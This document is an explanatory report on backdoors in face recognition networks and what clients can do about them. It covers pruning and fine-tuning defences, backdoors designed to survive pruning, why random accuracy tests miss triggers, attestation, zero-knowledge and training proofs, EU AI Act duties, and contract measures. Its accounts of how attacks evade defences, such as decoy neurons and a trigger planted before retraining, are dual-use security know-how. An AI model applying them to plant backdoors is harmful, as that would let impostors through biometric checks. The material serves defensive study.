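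The extractors trained with randomly shuffled labels support this concern, because they learned to match wearers of the trigger even though no single name was given to many of the poisoned images. But that experiment used far more than 2,900 poisoned images, and nobody has shown that 2,900 spread over seven names would be enough.

A limit also does nothing against clean-label poisoning, although clean-label poisoning with a small patch hardly worked on extractors. A client that trains its own extractor should still set a limit, because it has little downside in a large dataset and blocks the simplest version of the attack.

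### Removing neurons and retraining

A client who receives a finished network can try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the earlier finding that some neurons respond to a trigger but are almost inactive on ordinary images. The client runs clean photographs through the network, measures each neuron's average output and removes neurons one by one, starting with the least active. The client stops when accuracy has dropped by more than a set amount, such as four percentage points.

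In one test, researchers planted a backdoor in a DeepID network that recognised 1,283 people. They digitally added sunglasses to photographs of 180 people and relabelled the photographs as the target person. Removing neurons from the last convolutional layer cut the attack's success rate to 0% before the network's accuracy had fallen much.

The team then designed an attack to defeat its own defence. The attacker trains a clean network, removes its quiet neurons and trains the remaining ones on poisoned data, so the backdoor forms in neurons that the network also uses for ordinary faces. The attacker then puts the removed neurons back, adjusted so that they stay quiet. The client's program removes these neurons first, which leaves the backdoor in place. As the program removed more neurons, the face network's accuracy fell below 23% before the attack stopped working.

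Fine-tuning avoids the decoys by training the network further on clean images, in small steps, which changes the weights of the active neurons. Fine-pruning first removes inactive neurons, then fine-tunes the rest. Each cell below gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy on clean inputs.

| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 100% / 97.8% | 0% / 97.8% | 0% / 97.8% |
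| Faces, attack with decoys | 99.8% / 97.4% | 0% / 97.8% | 0% / 97.7% |
| Spoken digits, ordinary attack | 77.0% / 99.0% | 43.5% / 99.0% | 2.0% / 98.8% |
| Road signs, ordinary attack | 99.1% / 84.9% | 92.1% / 85.7% | 28.8% / 87.3% |

On faces, fine-tuning alone removed both backdoors, so the evidence for removing neurons before fine-tuning comes from the speech and road-sign tasks. Liu and colleagues explain that fine-tuning can't change a neuron that never responds to clean images, because training adjusts only neurons that affect the output. That fits the results on those two tasks, but it doesn't explain why fine-tuning worked so well on the face network. Perhaps some clean photographs partly activated the sunglasses neurons, for example because the people in them wore glasses.

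### Backdoors that survive fine-pruning

Later face experiments overturned the result for fine-pruning. In *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019), the attacker publishes a face network with a backdoor aimed at a person who isn't yet on its list of names. The attacker computes a trigger that makes the network's internal values at layer 14 of 16 resemble those produced by the target's photographs, then retrains the network to strengthen the resemblance. Finally, the attacker restores the original list of names, so the published network has no output for the target.

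The backdoor starts to work when a client adapts the network to its own staff and the target is among them. In the test, the client kept the first 14 layers and trained the last two on 6,000 photographs of 65 people. The trigger then worked every time, but accuracy was 91.8%, compared with more than 97% when the client started from a clean network. Even when the attacker had only one photograph of the target, the attack succeeded 92.4% of the time on average.

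Fine-pruning was not a practical way to remove the backdoor. The attack's success rate began to fall only after the client had removed a quarter of the neurons, and by the end of pruning accuracy was below 11.5%. Fine-tuning cut the success rate to 0% if the client also retrained layers before the fourteenth. But accuracy fell as the client retrained more layers, because 6,000 photographs were too few for so many weights. The client also wouldn't know which layer the attacker had chosen, so it would be safest retraining the whole network.

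Sun and colleagues found that fine-pruning removed their make-up backdoor only by also reducing accuracy on clean images. In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, the attack's success rate stayed high when a related pruning method used its standard threshold, and fell only at a stricter one. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) describes another way to make a network use the same neurons for the backdoor and for ordinary images. In its experiments, which didn't use faces, pruning removed useful neurons before the ones involved in the backdoor.

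Retraining every layer has therefore worked better on faces than removing neurons, but the evidence comes from a few closed-set experiments. An attacker might also be able to choose weights from which the backdoor would survive fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues can't rule this out, because fine-tuning continues training from the attacker's weights. They suggest adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would erase any backdoor, but it would also erase what the network had learned, so the client would be training from scratch.

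### Repairing an open-set extractor

To fine-tune an extractor, the client has to attach a new classifying layer and train on clean, labelled photographs of many people. A company's 200 employees are unlikely to be enough. Voth and colleagues' extractors, trained on 100 people, were far too inaccurate to use. Fine-tuning a good extractor on so few people might not make it that inaccurate, but could still make it worse at recognising anyone else.

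Repair makes more sense for a client who has a large dataset it trusts but can't afford to train from scratch. One extra pass through MS1MV2 would take only about 6% of the computation Deng and colleagues used to train ArcFace. It is unknown whether one pass would remove a backdoor, because Le Roux and colleagues tested no repair method on their extractors. It might not, because their backdoor puts triggered faces in a part of the embedding space that ordinary faces don't use, and training on ordinary faces may leave that part unchanged.

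The nearest published result is for MIMIC, which weakened the backdoor in *FIDA*'s self-supervised encoder but made the encoder much less accurate.

Weight surgery should be easier to repair, because it changes only the last layer. The earlier layers still carry the information that the attacker deleted from the embedding. A client with enough clean, labelled faces could discard the last layer and train a new one, although nobody seems to have published a test of this. Everyone would then have to enrol again, because embeddings from the new layer wouldn't match the stored ones.

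The client also has no direct way to check whether a repair has worked. The researchers could measure the attack's success rate before and after repair because they had made the triggers. A client without the trigger can measure only accuracy on ordinary faces, which was already normal with the backdoor present. The client could reconstruct a possible trigger and train the network to ignore it, but that would help only if the reconstructed pattern activated the same backdoor as the real one.

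## What protects a client who cannot see the training or the weights?

When one company trains the network, hosts it and returns match scores to the client, the client can only submit photographs, look at the scores and make demands in the contract.

### Why accuracy tests miss a backdoor

NIST's public evaluation uses ordinary photographs, so a backdoor barely changes a developer's error rates on it. The evaluation also covers the software that the developer submits, so the results don't show that the developer's hosted service runs the same network.

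A client that runs its own tests would have to come across the trigger by luck. If a share $p$ of photographs contains something that activates the backdoor, the chance that $n$ random photographs include at least one of them is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the client needs

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

If one photograph in 100,000 contains the trigger, a client needs about 300,000 photographs for a 95% chance of including one that does. An all-to-one backdoor in an extractor causes a false match only when two people both wear the trigger, so the client needs at least two such photographs. That raises the number to about 474,000, and comparing each with all the others makes 112 billion pairs. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, those comparisons would also produce about 11 million ordinary false matches, and the client would have to pick out the one caused by the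 trigger. A patch of random coloured dots appears in far fewer than one photograph in 100,000, so even this test would miss it.

Weight surgery that makes a model treat two people as the same person needs no trigger, but a test can reveal it only with photographs of both. If the attacker chose the pair from a population of 10 million and the client tests 10,000 random people, the chance that the test includes both is one in a million. The client would have to test about 7 million people for a 50% chance. A client that tests all its employees will include the victim, but if it compares them with 10,000 random strangers, the chance of including the impostor is only 1 in 1,000.

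Test results mean even less if the supplier knows the test images in advance. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) examines schemes in which a supplier proves cryptographically that a hidden model passes an audit. By forging training data to suit a known audit set, a supplier could certify a model as over 99% accurate when it scored under 30% on new data of the same kind. Six of the nine published schemes examined were at least partly vulnerable. The paper proposes making the supplier commit to a model before the auditor draws fresh test data. This prevents the forgery, but the audit can still miss a backdoor, because fresh photographs of ordinary faces are no more likely to contain its trigger.

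### Proving which network ran

A host can replace the network after any test. Signatures, secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can tie the service to one agreed network, but they don't prove that the network had no backdoor when the two sides agreed on it. They are most useful after an independent auditor has examined the weights, because they can show that the host still uses those weights.

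A signed list of hashes is the easiest option. The model-signing format from OpenSSF, an open-source security group, lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the whole list with one digital signature. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains that a valid signature confirms the model is what its creators intended. The signature is still valid if the creator planted a backdoor, so it protects only against later tampering. A client of a hosted service can't check for that tampering because it never receives the files. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif has proposed that providers also sign each answer. A dishonest host could still sign a false answer, but the client could use the signed record in a later dispute.

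Secure hardware lets the client check remotely what the host is running. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that protects code and data even if someone has compromised the operating system. As *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) explains, the hardware can also attest to what it is running by sending a signed statement with a hash of the program. The client compares this hash with the hash of the program and weights that the auditor approved.

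Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that most attestation covers only the starting state. An attacker who exploits a bug in the software could later swap the weights, or send a request to a different network, without changing the attestation. Their system, EVOLVE, passes the program's memory writes through a monitor, which records whether anything except the requested operation changed the output. On average, this multiplied running time by 1.07 for decision trees and 2.13 for simple neural networks. They did not test it on a face extractor.

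EVOLVE doesn't protect against physical attacks, which a host is well placed to carry out because it owns the machine. *PAL*M* (2026), which extends attestation to datasets and training on graphics processors, cites TEE.fail, an attack that breaks secure hardware by tapping the connection to its memory. The attestation would also have to cover the stored embeddings, or the host could still add an impostor's.

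### Proofs for every answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets the client check the host's computation without trusting a chip. The host first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the committed weights produced that answer from the client's photograph. This is slow because the software has to rewrite the entire calculation as equations over whole numbers and account for every intermediate value, while AI chips get their speed from low-precision arithmetic (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

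Published timings cover image classifiers about the size of a face extractor. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, tested ResNet-50, which has 25.6 million weights, on a server with 64 threads and 4 terabytes of memory. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, tested VGG-16. The company Polyhedra gives its own figure for VGG-16 on very small images. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) covers only the matching step, proving on a laptop that two face embeddings of 512 numbers each are close enough.

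| What the proof covers | Time to make it | Time to check it |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 224 × 224 image (*ZKTorch*) | 6,270 seconds | 63 seconds |
| VGG-16 (Qu and colleagues) | 12.6 seconds | – |
| VGG-16, 32 × 32 image (Polyhedra) | 2.2 seconds | – |
| Comparison of two face embeddings | 6.7 seconds | 0.3 seconds |

At the ResNet-50 figure, a border gate with 10,000 travellers a day would need about 726 servers working around the clock. At 12.6 seconds per face, it would need two. Polyhedra's images have about a twelfth as many pixels as a 112 × 112 face, so its time might rise to about 27 seconds if it grew in proportion to the number of pixels. Qu and colleagues report that their proof takes ten times as long as running the network on an ordinary processor, which implies about 1.3 seconds per image without a proof. The larger ArcFace network runs in 15 milliseconds, so a service that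 used it would slow down by much more than a factor of ten.

The host could save money by proving only a random sample of answers, which the client chooses afterwards. A 1% sample would soon expose a host that used the wrong network for everyone, but would have only a 1% chance of including a single false answer that let an impostor in. The client would do better to demand proofs for the matches that matter most, such as entry to a secure area.

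Much faster proofs exist, but they rely on less reliable assumptions. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the host commits to all the network's internal values, and the client checks a few of them. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this approach assumes that if a network's answers differ enough from those of the agreed network, its internal values must also differ measurably. This helps the client detect a host that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it offers much less protection against a backdoored copy, which gives nearly the same answers as the agreed network on ordinary photographs.

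A proof can also cover a property of a hidden network instead of a single answer. *Certified but Private* (2026) proves properties of small handwritten-digit classifiers. A proof took about 23 seconds for a network with two layers of 20 neurons and 42 seconds for one with two layers of 1,024. Ruling out a backdoor this way would first require showing that no small pattern makes different people match, and nobody can yet do that for a full-sized extractor.

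### Proving how the network was trained

A proof of training can show that a trainer used only the agreed images and program. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning a large language model takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving a two-day training run would take more than five years.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a faster method that checks only some of the training steps. The trainer's computer records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every update, in a signed chain that nobody can edit unnoticed. A checking program then repeats randomly chosen updates to see whether they give the recorded result. Training a language model with 2 billion weights took up to 19% longer with this method. The practical version assumes that the trainer can't tamper with a deliberately scrambled program running on the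 trainer's own machine.

With this method, a verifier needs at least the final weights to rule out undeclared training data, and also needs the training data to confirm that the trainer left nothing out. A client that sees only match scores therefore has to rely on an auditor with more access. The auditor would catch a trainer who added poisoned images to a clean dataset or changed the loss function. But if the agreed dataset already contained 2,900 photographs with the trigger, a trainer who used them all would still receive a valid certificate.

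### What laws and standards require

The EU's AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems, but many face recognition systems are not in that category. Annex III of the text adopted in 2024 covers remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement, typically at a distance. It also covers systems that sort people by sensitive characteristics or infer their emotions, but not systems that only verify a person's claimed identity. A system that searches a crowd for people on a watchlist is therefore high-risk, where the law permits it at all. Face unlock on a phone and a gate that compares travellers with their passports are not high-risk under this heading, and a staff door that opens by face recognition probably isn't either.

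For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the 2024 text of the EU AI Act requires measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and tampering with pretrained components. This clearly covers backdoors, but the article doesn't prescribe a test for them, though technical standards could. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that companies that follow the official standards will be presumed to comply, but the standards were still unpublished in July 2026.

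The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, which include biometrics (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI built into certain regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

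Article 25 of the Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The 2026 regulation makes breaches of this duty punishable by fines. However, the 2024 text exempts most free, open-source components, so a provider that downloads a face extractor from a model zoo may have no such agreement with the extractor's publisher.

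In the United States, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies attacks, including backdoor poisoning, by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. Clients and suppliers can use its terms as a shared vocabulary for contracts, but the report is voluntary and doesn't require any test.

Neither of the international biometric standards ISO/IEC 19795 and ISO/IEC 30107 requires a test for backdoors, so a client that wants one has to ask for it in the contract. ISO/IEC 19795 explains how to measure error rates, and ISO/IEC 30107 explains how to test whether a system detects photographs, masks and other fakes. A laboratory using ISO/IEC 30107 chooses which fakes to present, so it would find a sticky-note trigger only by chance.

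### What to ask for in a contract

| Measure | Attacks it can stop | Attacks it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Second supplier, with both required to accept | Impersonation through a backdoor in one network, or a false answer from one host | The same poisoned data in both networks; large triggers that also affect clean networks |
| Human check of matches | Impostors who don't resemble the enrolled person | Lookalikes; people whom the system fails to match at all |
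| Supervised enrolment | Two-step attacks with a visible trigger | One-to-one backdoors, master faces and merged identities |
| Records of data origin | Changes to images after collection | Poisoning by the original collector; tampering by the trainer |
| Audit rights | Basic weight surgery and crude poisoning; with attestation, later swaps | Backdoors that current tests can't detect |

A second supplier is useful even if neither company reveals the embeddings that model pairing needs. The client can send each photograph to both services and open the door only if both report a match. This also protects against a host that deliberately returns false answers. However, the client pays for two services and turns away more genuine users. If one service wrongly rejects 4.7% of them and the other 5.8%, requiring both to accept would reject about 10%, assuming their errors are independent. For a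 watchlist, where the attacker wants to avoid recognition, the client should instead raise an alarm if either service finds a match, although this would produce more false alarms.

The two suppliers must use different networks, because every copy of a backdoored network would give the same wrong answer. Xia and colleagues describe replicated execution, in which several providers run the same calculation and resolve any disagreement. This can expose a provider that runs a different calculation, but not a backdoor in the network they all run.

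A human check can also catch a dishonest host if the client keeps its own enrolment photographs. The reviewer should compare the camera image with the enrolment photograph, not just confirm the name on the screen. Backdoors can match people who look nothing alike, so some impostors are easier to spot than those in ordinary false matches. An attacker could, however, choose an impostor who resembles the accomplice or victim. For remote identification, Article 14 of the AI Act's 2024 text generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control.

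Supervised enrolment makes that human check more reliable by giving the reviewer a clear photograph to compare. For a staff door, these two measures are probably the best place to start, because they require neither the supplier's cooperation nor knowledge of the trigger.

Records of data origin need the supplier's cooperation. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a group that develops standards for tracing digital content, describes storing a dataset's hash in a signed record so that later changes can be detected. The client could require these records from both of its suppliers for every training dataset, and use them to check that the two networks don't share a dataset.

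Audit rights are most useful when they cover the running service as well as the delivered network. The contract could let an independent auditor examine the weights, training records and stored embeddings in confidence, and require the host to attest afterwards that it still uses the approved version. Each update would need a new examination, since the old attestation would not cover the new weights. The client should also require the host to keep signed logs of changes to the stored embeddings.
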